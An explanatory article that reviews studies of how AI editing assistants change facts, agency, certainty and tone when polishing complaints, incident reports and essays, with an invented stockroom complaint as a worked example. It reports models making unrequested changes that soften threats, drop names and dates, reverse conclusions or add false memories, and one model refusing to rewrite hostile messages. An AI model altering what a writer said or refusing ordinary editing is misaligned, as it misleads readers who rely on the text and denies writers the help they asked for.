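# How AI editing tools change the facts in complaints, incident reports and official letters

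## How an edit can change what a document says

An AI editing tool is a program that rewrites text someone has written. Often it is a general chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Someone pastes in an email, a complaint or a report, asks the assistant to fix the grammar or make it sound more professional, and gets back a new version ready to send. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp reports for the polling company Gallup that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and that 51% of those workers used it for writing and editing, the most common use.

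A slight change in meaning is harmless in a party invitation but can do a good deal of harm in a *consequential document*, a text that others rely on to decide something about a person, such as a complaint, an incident report, a care note, a witness statement or a letter to an authority. The HR officer or judge who reads it usually didn't witness the events, so they work from the text and can't ask about a detail they don't know is missing.

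An *editing assistant* is a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it), used alone or inside another product, that rewrites text a person has supplied. *Polishing* is rewriting that the person requested to improve grammar, clarity, tone or professionalism, without asking for any change of content. *Drafting* is producing a new document from a recording, notes or a short prompt. Polishing starts from a finished human text, so anyone who keeps the original can compare the two versions line by line. Drafting has no finished original to compare, and evidence about one task does not automatically hold for the other. A *material fact* is a fact whose loss or change could alter what the reader of the document decides. For example, the name of the person who shut a stockroom door is more likely to be material than the door's colour.

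### Why any sentence can change

A chat assistant usually edits a text by generating the whole passage again from the instruction and the original, whereas a human copy-editor changes a word or a comma and leaves the rest of the page alone. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) explains that language models write once, from left to right, adding one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Even a sentence that looks untouched is therefore a new copy, and nothing in the process prevents a date or a name from changing.

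Diab took another approach to building an editor, training small models to edit a draft with a cursor that moves, deletes, inserts and stops. Any text the cursor leaves alone stays exactly as it was. The cursor models did better on a standard score for edited text than ordinary rewriting models of the same size and training data, but the rewriting models were better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. So a model that regenerates a passage can change any part of it, but doesn't necessarily do so.

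A model may not edit more safely when it has tools for making small changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long chains of edits to working documents. In the main experiment, the models wrote out the modified files in full. Four of them were also given tools for targeted changes and did slightly worse with them, losing a further 6% on average by the end of twenty steps. The tasks were much heavier than polishing a letter (one involved splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging it again), and none of the models is newer than spring 2026. The amount of damage therefore doesn't carry over to lighter edits or newer models, but the type of error probably does. The errors were sparse, severe and silent, so someone checking a page that reads well could miss a serious one.

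Commercial products distinguish between editing a selection and rewriting the whole text. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024), which announced a separate editing window for ChatGPT, said the company had trained the model to make targeted edits when users selected text and otherwise to favour rewrites. OpenAI's current instructions, *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, similarly tell users to select a passage to change that passage, or to leave the text unselected to revise the whole draft. If someone pastes in a complaint and types "make this professional" without selecting a passage, the tool is therefore likely to revise the whole complaint.

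It is also not always easy to see what an edit changed. When ChatGPT's canvas appeared, VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Canvas challenging Claude Artifacts* described users of the ordinary chat scrolling back and forth to compare versions. OpenAI later added a button to canvas that marked additions in green and deletions in red, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's Canvas now shows tracked changes*. By 2026, canvas worked only with an older model, according to a complaint by the user AlfonsoFara in *Feature request* on OpenAI's forum. The controls OpenAI lists for its current writing blocks include undo and redo, but no marked-up comparison.

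*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) found that human editors tend to group changes that depend on each other into self-contained edits that keep the meaning. Models often scatter their edits through the text and tend to change its meaning notably. Scattered edits are harder to accept or reject one by one.

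Fluency also makes a changed fact harder to notice than a misspelling, because a well-formed sentence gives no sign that it has replaced a different one. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models retell about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as stories. One article reported that a man in Cagliari had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and allegedly raped her. In the story version, he invites her, they talk, and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". Each clause has a subject and is in the active voice, but the wording now presents the alleged assault as something the conversation turned into, rather than something the man did.

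Across the collection, the stories had about half as many passives without an agent as the articles, so by that measure they were clearer. Even so, the models that Park and colleagues used as judges found missing actors six times as often in stories as in summaries. Checking individual claims did not solve the problem. Among the 562 stories that contradicted nothing in their source, at least one judge found distorted responsibility in 34%, although two judges agreed on only 27 stories. Storytelling gives a model far more freedom than polishing does, so we can infer little about edited letters from these rates. But the Cagliari passage shows that a text can become smoother and contain no false sentence, yet no longer identify who acted.

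### The kinds of change

Most of the changes that matter fall under seven headings. The examples here are invented.

- *Omission*: a fact in the source is absent from the rewrite. "She fell on Sunday and hit her head" becomes "She fell on Sunday".
- *Softening*: the rewrite describes the same event as less serious, less deliberate or less certain. "He shoved me" becomes "He brushed against me".
- *Lost agency*: agency is who the text says did what to whom. "The nurse gave him the wrong tablets" becomes "A medication error occurred".
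- *Certainty shift*: a claim gets stronger or weaker. "I think the light was red" becomes "The light was red".
- *Lost or added precision*: "at 6.40 pm" becomes "in the evening", or the other way round.
- *Inflation*: the rewrite adds claims, legal labels, precision or confidence that the source does not contain. "He keeps making jokes about my accent" becomes "He has subjected me to sustained racial harassment".
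- *Reversal*: the rewrite says the opposite. "I never agreed to the new hours" becomes "I agreed to the new hours".

The headings overlap. Adding an exact time that the writer never gave is both added precision and inflation. Rewriting a single clause can soften an act and also hide who did it.

An edit can hide who did something in several grammatical ways. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists the passive voice ("Mistakes were made" in place of "The CEO made mistakes") and nominalization, which turns a verb into a noun, so that "The army destroyed it" becomes "The destruction occurred". Park and colleagues add two other losses. In what they call causal fading, "Died from the shelling" becomes a statement that there was shelling and there were deaths. An injury claim can depend on the word "from". In claim laundering, something the police said is restated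 as fact, which can matter in a witness statement because its meaning can depend on who said what.

Such changes can occur even when the request is narrow. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a passage in which a student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

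### A worked example

The following complaint is invented, as is the polished version of it. An employee writes:

> On 3 March at about 4 pm my supervisor, Dan Reeve, grabbed my arm in the stockroom and said I would lose my shifts if I told anyone. I told HR on 5 March and nobody replied. I think Priya saw it.

An editing assistant, asked to make this sound professional, returns:

> In early March an uncomfortable interaction took place with my supervisor in the stockroom, during which concerns about my shifts were raised. I subsequently contacted HR and look forward to a response. Priya witnessed the incident.

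The original makes nine claims, and only the place comes through intact.

| | Claim in the original | Polished version | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It happened on 3 March | "In early March" | Lost precision |
| 2 | It was about 4 pm | Nothing | Omission |
| 3 | The person was the supervisor, Dan Reeve | "my supervisor" | The role stays, the name goes |
| 4 | He grabbed the writer's arm | "an uncomfortable interaction took place" | Softening and lost agency |
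| 5 | It was in the stockroom | "in the stockroom" | Intact |
| 6 | He said the writer would lose shifts for telling anyone | "concerns about my shifts were raised" | Softening and lost agency; the threat is gone |
| 7 | The writer told HR on 5 March | "I subsequently contacted HR" | Lost precision; "told" becomes "contacted" |
| 8 | Nobody replied | "look forward to a response" | Omission; a courtesy takes its place |
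| 9 | The writer thinks Priya saw it | "Priya witnessed the incident" | Certainty shift, upwards |

These losses are not equally serious. HR can look up who the supervisor is, so the missing name may do little harm inside the company but more if the letter reaches an outside body. The loss in the fourth claim is more serious, because someone reading about an "uncomfortable interaction" has no reason to suspect physical contact. In the sixth, the words "if I told anyone" made the remark a threat meant to keep the employee quiet. Without those words, and without a speaker, a reader could easily think the employee raised the concerns about shifts, which nearly reverses the original claim.

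The eighth claim was a complaint about HR itself. The rewrite turns it into a pleasantry and also removes the date, 5 March, so readers can't tell from the letter how long HR has been silent.

The change about Priya differs from the others because it makes the case look stronger than the employee knew it to be. If Priya tells the investigator that she saw nothing, the letter will contain a false statement that the employee never made. Almost everything else in the rewrite is literally true, so a check for false sentences would catch little. An interaction did take place, and it was surely uncomfortable. The original has no grammatical mistakes, so an assistant asked only to fix grammar could have returned it unchanged.

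### When the tone is part of the content

An AI assistant can sometimes change a document's tone without changing its content, but sometimes the insulting or emotional wording is part of what the document reports. "This is a joke, I have waited six weeks for my pay" loses nothing material if the assistant cuts "This is a joke" and keeps the six weeks. But if it changes "He called me a lying cow in front of customers" to "He used inappropriate language", the reader can't judge how bad the insult was. Changing "I was so scared I locked myself in the toilet" to "I felt uncomfortable" leaves out how frightened the writer was and what they did as a result. Anger in a message sent the same evening may also help an investigator understand how the writer took the incident at the time, before anyone had a reason to prepare a case.

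Hesitation can also be a measurable sign of how accurate a statement is. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* describes two studies in which researchers interviewed people about a simulated crime and counted signs of effort in remembering in the transcripts, including pauses, fillers and hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". These signs were strongly related to whether a detail was accurate, and once the researchers took them into account, the witnesses' confidence added nothing to the prediction. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* reports that delays and hedges, both more frequent in wrong answers, were the strongest predictors, and that effort still predicted accuracy a couple of weeks later. The studies concern spoken answers. A written complaint has no audible pauses, but it can keep its hedges, and an investigator who reads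 "I think Priya saw it" knows to ask Priya.

When models are asked to improve personal stories, they remove some of the first-person and causal wording. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 first-person narratives to three leading models of early 2026. One prompt asked for an improved story "while preserving its meaning". The rewrites used about 9% fewer first-person pronouns. Clauses like "I walked" and "I saw" became rarer, as did causal words like "because", while abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone removed most of the added abstraction, but causal words still declined. Van Nuenen treats these mainly as changes of style because a computed measure of similarity in meaning stayed high. That seems fair for a story about a breakup, but in a complaint, "I left because he threatened me" and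 "He threatened me. I later left" are different allegations. Van Nuenen also notes that hesitation and irregularity in personal narratives may matter as evidence.

### What wording does to blame

Psychologists have tested whether it matters if a sentence has a person as its subject when readers can work out what happened anyway. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a short account of a restaurant fire. Mrs Smith stands up from dinner, a napkin lands on a candle, and soon the tablecloth and the carpet are burning. The account had two versions, which used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and described the same outcome. In the agentive version "she toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth, while in the non-agentive version "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited.

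Students who read the agentive version rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for the others. They also wanted her to pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 in damage, an average of $935 compared with $689.

To test whether the wording raised the payment only by increasing blame, Fausey and Boroditsky told a further 179 students how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. The payment was $426 when the panel found low blame and $974 when it found high blame, but the wording still made a separate difference of $153. A third study asked 589 people online about an event that nearly all of them already knew about, Justin Timberlake exposing Janet Jackson's breast at the 2004 Super Bowl. Participants who read that he "tore part of the bodice" assigned him 39% of the blame, compared with 30% among those who read that the bodice tore. The effect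 was about the same whether or not they also watched the video.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant studies and confirmed the results with a large sample of English speakers in the United States. It is uncertain whether the results hold in other languages, because among Croatian students the effect on blame was smaller and the study found no effect on the payment.

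*Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment about a more serious event, a police killing. The researchers randomly assigned 2,402 American adults to read one of four versions of a news story about it. The plainest headline began "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man". In the vaguest, he died "in an officer-involved shooting". People who read the vaguer versions were less likely to hold the officer morally responsible or to want penalties, and the effect tended to grow as the wording became vaguer. It was weaker when the story mentioned that the man was reportedly armed. The researchers also compared official statements from six police departments with television coverage of the same shootings, and found that vaguer statements were associated with vaguer coverage. This is a correlation, but it suggests that wording chosen in an early document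 can carry over into later accounts.

The readers in these experiments were students and online volunteers, and a trained investigator may be harder to sway. But the wording changes tested were milder than many real edits. Even the vaguest headline mentioned the shooting and the man's death, whereas the polished stockroom letter leaves out the grabbed arm.

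## What models changed when asked only to fix an essay

The experiments on blame show that wording affects readers, but they do not show how often an editing assistant changes wording unasked. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this using essays from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each of 86 university students had written an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, as if for a local newspaper. An expert commented on anything from word choice to evidence, and the student then revised the draft. None of the students had a chatbot, so their second drafts show how people change their own text.

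The researchers gave the first drafts to three small commercial models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku (labeled 3.5 Haiku in the charts and Haiku 4.5 in the sample essays). They asked for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion of the essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion. They ran these requests with and without the expert's comments.

The prompt for the "minimal" request was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length but not the number of changes, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as making only necessary corrections. The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is closer to what someone might type when asking a model to edit a complaint. But when the expert's comments were included, the model also received advice about claims and evidence.

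### How far the essays moved

The researchers used embeddings to estimate changes in meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers reduced each list to two numbers, then plotted each draft as a point and each revision as an arrow from the old draft to the new one. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and tended to point the same way, into an area of the plot that contained no human essays.

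The size of the shift, measured with an embedding model called MiniLM, depended heavily on the request. Without expert comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, while "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.347 and 0.240. GPT-5 mini's expansions, which added whole paragraphs, moved them by 0.361.

The expert's comments also affected how much the grammar edits changed meaning. Measured with a second embedding model, from Google, all three models' grammar edits scored between 0.010 and 0.013 without the comments. With them, Gemini's scored 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's 0.042. Abdulhai and colleagues' warning in their abstract that grammar-only requests significantly alter meaning refers to edits made with the comments. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks only for a grammar check can expect a much smaller change on average.

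The other main measure compares vocabulary. Let P(w) be the share of the original's words that are the word w, let Q(w) be the same share in the revision, and let M(w) be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w)),

summed over every word. It is 0 when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no word in common.

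The students' own revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3 on the measure of vocabulary change. General revisions by Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. "Minimal" rewrites made with the expert's comments averaged between 0.57 and 0.62, depending on the model, which was still more than Claude Haiku's general revisions.

The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays. When asked for "minimal" edits, they increased adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, while the students typically changed each category by less than 5%. In general revisions, words with positive associations became 37 to 54% more common and words with negative associations 24 to 38% more common. The essays were about cars, though, so they are a poor guide to how models edit hostility in an angry message.

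None of these scores can identify a changed fact. The vocabulary measure ignores word order, so "Dan pushed Priya" and "Priya pushed Dan" have a divergence of 0. Cutting one "perhaps" from a long essay barely changes the score, while replacing every "car" with "vehicle" raises it without altering any fact. Embeddings are just as hard to interpret. MiniLM also produced the high similarity scores, 0.84 to 0.90 on average, that led van Nuenen to treat rewrites of personal stories mainly as changes of style.

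### One draft in several versions

Changes to facts are easier to see in the sample essays than in the averages. One student opened with a car crash that injured friends on their way to a birthday celebration and then discussed whether self-driving cars would make roads safer. The table compares the student's two drafts with four of GPT-5 mini's versions.

| Version | The crash | The writer's position |
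|---|---|---|
| First draft | The road was "windy and slippery"; no cause given | Wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one |
| Student's own revision | Unchanged | Society should not popularise them |
| Grammar edit | Unchanged in substance | Wary and would not buy one |
| "Minimal" edit | Adds that the accident "has haunted me" | Wary and would not buy one |
| General edit | The road is "icy"; impaired judgment and a lapse of attention contributed | Supports their continued development, but would not buy one now |
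| Expansion | The writer remembers the trip as "laughing, distracted, in a rush" | Supports regulated use, but would not buy one until safeguards exist |

The student argued against self-driving cars in the second draft, while GPT-5 mini's general edit made the same starting text more favorable to them. The edit also added causes for a crash that the student had never explained. The original mentions tiredness, distraction and alcohol only as things that affect drivers generally, but the edit blames this crash partly on impaired judgment. In an incident report, that would be an accusation against a particular driver.

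When asked to expand an essay, the model added a false memory. The student had been waiting for friends to arrive, but the expanded version describes the mood of the trip as if the student had been in the car.

The grammar edit did not change what the student wrote about the crash. But where the student had stated that self-driving cars would be electric, GPT-5 mini wrote "if self-driving cars are electric". It also added a closing sentence about "new risks and uncertainties that give me pause". Neither change corrected a grammatical mistake.

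Claude Haiku's grammar edit of another student's conclusion did more damage. Besides dropping "perhaps" and reversing the comparison, it added that the tension would last until production costs came down and that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. In the new conclusion, America is not ready *because* the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which doesn't make sense. Claude may have taken the point about production costs from the expert's comments, but the grammar request should have ruled out acting on advice about content.

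Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count, so it is hard to say how common such reversals are. The students' revisions are also an odd standard for judging a grammar check, because the students were changing their arguments on purpose.

### When people wrote with a chatbot

The same paper includes an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and 55 to write with a GPT-4o mini chat window, which they could use as they liked. The researchers later classed 28 of the 55 as lightly influenced, because they said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and their chat logs supported this. They counted the other 27 as heavy users.

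A language model then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays by people without AI had been neutral, about 34% of those by heavy users would have been.

This result can't be attributed to the chatbot alone, because participants were randomly assigned access to it but chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and some of them would have stayed neutral anyway. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% comes from comparing only the heavy users with the people who had no AI.

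The heavy users were also mostly drafting text rather than polishing it. In one chat log, a participant asks for an objective point, then a more subjective one, then a passage that does justice to both, and finally types "Now reach a conclusion." The model concludes that the relationship is "multifaceted". The participant never says in these requests which answer to defend, so there is no opinion for the model to distort. This is a different failure from changing a position that someone has already written.

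One finding does apply to polishing. Heavy users rated their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. A writer's satisfaction with a text is therefore weak evidence that it still says what they meant.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared about 18,000 real peer reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference, using papers that had one human-written review and one that a detector classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews placed less emphasis on clarity and more on reproducibility and scalability. Their average score was 4.43, against 4.13 for the human reviews. That is a gap of 0.3 points, although the abstract mentions a "full point". AI had mostly drafted these texts too, rather than edited them, and the reviewers who used AI may already have differed from those who didn't.

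### Personal stories and stronger models

No one appears to have repeated the essay study with larger models, but van Nuenen's study of personal stories is similar. It used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so small models alone cannot explain the results. Besides asking the models to "improve" a story, van Nuenen asked them simply to "rewrite" it.

Asking a model to "improve" an essay or to "rewrite" it made almost no difference. All 13 measures of style moved in the same direction under both requests, with an average effect of 1.11 standard deviations for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite". First-person pronouns became less common under both. Van Nuenen's figures for fewer causal words and more abstract nouns come from the "improve" request. The models differed a good deal in how much they changed the text, with an average effect of 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45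 for Gemini.

When van Nuenen asked the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the average effect fell by about a third, to 0.76. The instruction cut the increase in emotional words by roughly 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15%. This suggests that a model told to "keep my voice" while polishing a complaint may add fewer emotional words but still remove some phrases like "I saw".

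Claude sometimes added embellishments even when told to keep the narrator's voice. One narrator describes noticing that a stranger on a chat server had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and sending them a message. Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted" and set the scene "one evening", although the original sentence gave no time of day.

### Whether "may" stays "may"

Stylistic measures miss many changes in certainty, because swapping "may" for "does" hardly affects the style of a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured these changes directly. They gave models single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports to paraphrase or to rewrite for another audience. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, without being told which was which. In one X-ray report, a lung disease was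 one possible explanation for what the radiologist saw, but the small model Qwen3 8B gave it as the cause.

Across five models, plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38% of the medical ones. Most of the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, usually 1.5 to 2 times as often, but Llama 3.3 weakened the medical sentences more often than it strengthened them.

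Larger models did somewhat better on some tasks but did not solve the problem. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed.

| Smaller and larger model | Scientific finding rewritten as news | Medical sentence paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 44%, 46% | 26%, 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 75%, 56% | 29%, 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75%, 70% | 24%, 19% |

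These percentages include slight shifts, which people often disagree about. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare pairs of sentences, agreement was low, though the model's ratings matched the group's average better than a typical individual's did. By the same measure, 24% of news sentences written by human journalists also differed in certainty from the scientific finding they reported, although the journalists may have had information that the models lacked.

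The rates also fell sharply when the models worked on longer texts. Certainty changed in 2 to 5% of sentences in whole X-ray reports and in 15 to 25% of claims in scientific abstracts. Belem and colleagues have checked their method for longer texts less thoroughly, but these figures are probably a better guide to a polished letter than the single-sentence ones. Even a low rate can matter if the altered sentence describes what a witness saw.

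When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences, each time working from its own last version, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A user who keeps asking for another polish puts their text through much the same process.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of scientific paraphrases that altered the original claim only from 51% to 40%. The instruction about certainty mainly balanced the errors, so the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them.

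Model summaries and rewrites can also shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text, according to *Epistemic Erosion* (Nnamdi et al., 2026), as cited in *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026). Kaliutau's own experiment mainly tests whether AI judges notice such changes, but it required a set of rewrites. Kaliutau told the model Gemma 4 31B to reword nearly every sentence of a passage while keeping all its facts and qualifications. In a review of 24 of these rewrites, 20 contained a possible change of meaning besides the one Kaliutau had deliberately introduced. Polishing usually involves far less rewording, but the instruction to keep the qualifications was as clear as most users would make it.

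### Why models change more than they need to

How much the models changed depended partly on the request. Grammar edits changed the student essays far less than rewrites did, and the expert's comments roughly tripled the effect of a grammar request. But *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models asked to correct grammar, with no limit on how much they may edit, routinely mix necessary corrections with optional changes for fluency.

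Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, but this randomness does not cause the odd changes. When van Nuenen repeated the rewriting at three levels of randomness, including none, the pattern of changes was nearly identical. Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness made changes in certainty more common.

A model might also shift a text towards views it would agree with if asked. This would fit Abdulhai and colleagues' impression that the edited essays moved towards support for self-driving cars. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with each of a set of scientific claims, and found no meaningful link between agreement and stronger wording. Nobody has run the same test on the car essays, where the result could differ because the claims are opinions.

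Another proposal is that models pull every text towards one formal, polished style. Van Nuenen's results fit this well, since texts further from that style changed more. The models removed many contractions from transcribed speech, fewer from Reddit posts and hardly any from written recollections that were already fairly formal. In Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, models likewise brought the weakest scientific abstracts up to average and made the best ones worse. However, human editors also tended to make the best passages worse, and some of this may be statistical, since a text with an unusually high score has more room to fall than to rise. The proposal also describes what the models do without explaining where they learned it.

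The most common explanation is preference training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, companies typically train it further on people's judgments of which of several answers is better. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this rewards prose that most readers find convincing, but doesn't reward preserving an individual writer's meaning. Someone comparing two polished letters may well choose the smoother one without checking it against the original. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research on question answering, which found that models favoured confident wording after preference training and that the people judging the answers penalised expressions of uncertainty.

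That is suggestive, but none of these studies tested the explanation on editing. A direct test would have the same model edit the same letters before and after preference training. Van Nuenen says the study of narratives cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of the original training text, instruction training or a product's default settings.

There is better evidence that further training can reduce the problem. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained a model to make arguments more appropriate for a discussion. They rewarded it for edits that stayed close to the original meaning, read fluently and followed the patterns of human editors. The model learned to work sentence by sentence, suggesting changes that a user could accept or reject one at a time. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were almost as appropriate as those from a full rewrite.

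## Polished messages that hide how serious a complaint is

An edit can keep every fact in a message and still make a furious or frightened writer sound calm. This matters when a caseworker or moderator with hundreds of messages waiting uses the wording to decide which to deal with first. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) used a set of tests they call MEZZO to measure how much a reader can still tell about a writer's state after a model has polished the message.

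### How MEZZO works

In Chen and Chen's setup, a sender in some state, such as mild annoyance or rage, writes a message. A language model, the polisher, rewrites it, and a reader estimates the sender's state from the rewritten text. Nobody can observe that state directly, so Chen and Chen used messages that people had already rated, for example for toxicity (how hostile or abusive a message is), and treated the ratings as the true state. Their main reader was a small language model they trained to predict the ratings, and no people judged the polished messages.

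The main score, retention, compares how well the reader does after polishing with how well it did before:

retention = corr(estimates from polished messages, human ratings) / corr(estimates from original messages, human ratings)

Here "corr" is usually a rank correlation, which is 1 if the reader puts the messages in the same order as the human raters and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Suppose people rank five messages from mildest to most hostile. The reader ranks the originals in the same order except that it swaps the two most hostile, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. When it ranks the polished versions, it swaps the two mildest and puts the most hostile message third, below two milder ones. The correlation falls to 0.6, so retention is 0.6/0.9, or 67%.

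In the study itself, the reader's correlation with human toxicity ratings was 0.830 on the original messages. After Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, polished them, the correlation fell to 0.345, so retention was 42% (0.345/0.830).

The information may survive a drop like this. If a polisher always turned "furious" into "disappointed", readers would underestimate the anger at first but could learn what "disappointed" stood for. But if the polisher also left "disappointed" alone wherever a writer had used it, readers could not tell furious customers from disappointed ones. Chen and Chen call the first case a shift and the second a collapse.

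To separate the two, Chen and Chen retrained the reader on polished messages paired with the ratings of the originals. For toxicity, this raised its correlation from 0.345 to 0.533, closing 39% of the gap to 0.830. For politeness, it closed 54% of the gap. Chen and Chen treat the rest as lost, although a stronger reader trained on more than their roughly 4,000 messages might recover more of it.

Another test used a general chat model, Qwen3-14B, as the reader. When told that an AI had polished the message and asked to judge what the original writer felt, the model recovered only 6% of the performance it had lost on toxicity. A label saying "edited with AI" might therefore do little to help someone judge how angry a complainant was.

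### How much of each signal survived

The collection held 33,841 short English texts, including tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news stories. Chen and Chen tested six social signals: emotion intensity, politeness, toxicity, irony, empathy and distress. They also checked whether the reader could still identify a text's topic and tell whether it was positive or negative.

Four small open models polished the messages. The main request was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Three of the models also received requests to fix only the grammar, to make the message sound more professional, and to polish it while preserving the writer's exact tone. As a control, Chen and Chen translated every message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it.

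Across these 14 conditions, for every 10% of words changed, retention fell by 9.7 percentage points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for emotion intensity, 2.1 for distress and less than one for irony and empathy. The models differed greatly. The table compares the mildest and the heaviest editor.

| Polisher and request | Words changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Distress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
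| Qwen3-14B, grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, polish but keep tone | 2% | 100% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish but keep tone | 37% | 64% | 74% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 78% |
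| Translation into German and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 98% |

When asked only to polish, Qwen3-14B kept between 94 and 105% of each of the six signals. (A score above 100% means the reader did slightly better with the polished messages.) Qwen3-8B kept at least 90% of each. The study's worst results, including the 42% retention and the 39% recovery, all come from Llama-3.1-8B. So polishing can hide hostility but does not have to. Chen and Chen did not test the larger commercial models that most people use.

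Which words a tool changes matters as well as how many. Translation changed twice as many words as Qwen3-14B's polishing but kept nearly as much of the toxicity signal. Llama removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it, while Qwen3-14B removed it from only 26%. Llama also removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained it.

The models preserved nearly everything when asked to fix only the grammar. Grammar edits also changed the least in the essay experiments. Asking for a professional tone caused the greatest loss with both models. Asking them to keep the tone worked with Qwen3-14B, but only because it then changed almost nothing. Llama rewrote as much as before, and its edits still removed about a third of the toxicity signal.

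Maddox (2026), in *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?*, describes a Warwick Business School study in which a model paraphrased 50,000 tweets about climate change. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both moved towards neutral, even when the researchers focused the instruction on grammar or told the model to preserve the sentiment. This seems to contradict the result for grammar requests, but the two findings may be compatible because the Warwick team measured the strength of the emotion, while retention depends on the order of the messages. If a model made every message 20% milder, the order would stay the same and retention would be 100%.

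### Who disappears from the top of the list

Llama's polishing softened the most hostile messages far more than the mild ones. The reader's toxicity estimates fell by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth of messages and by 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. In one comment, Llama replaced "some drunk moron will start another one soon" with a statement that it was only a matter of time before another incident occurred.

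Chen and Chen then simulated using software to search a pool of messages for the most hostile tenth, when half of the senders had polished theirs with Llama. The software found 73% of the hostile senders who had written without help and 6% of those who had polished their messages. It had learned only from unpolished text, so these results apply to platforms that haven't adapted their software to polished messages. The difference would probably be much smaller with a lighter editor such as Qwen3-14B.

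Llama also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity test, nearly all of them very hostile. Chen and Chen left these messages out when they calculated retention. Counting each refusal as the message the reader receives would lower Llama's toxicity score from 42% to 31%.

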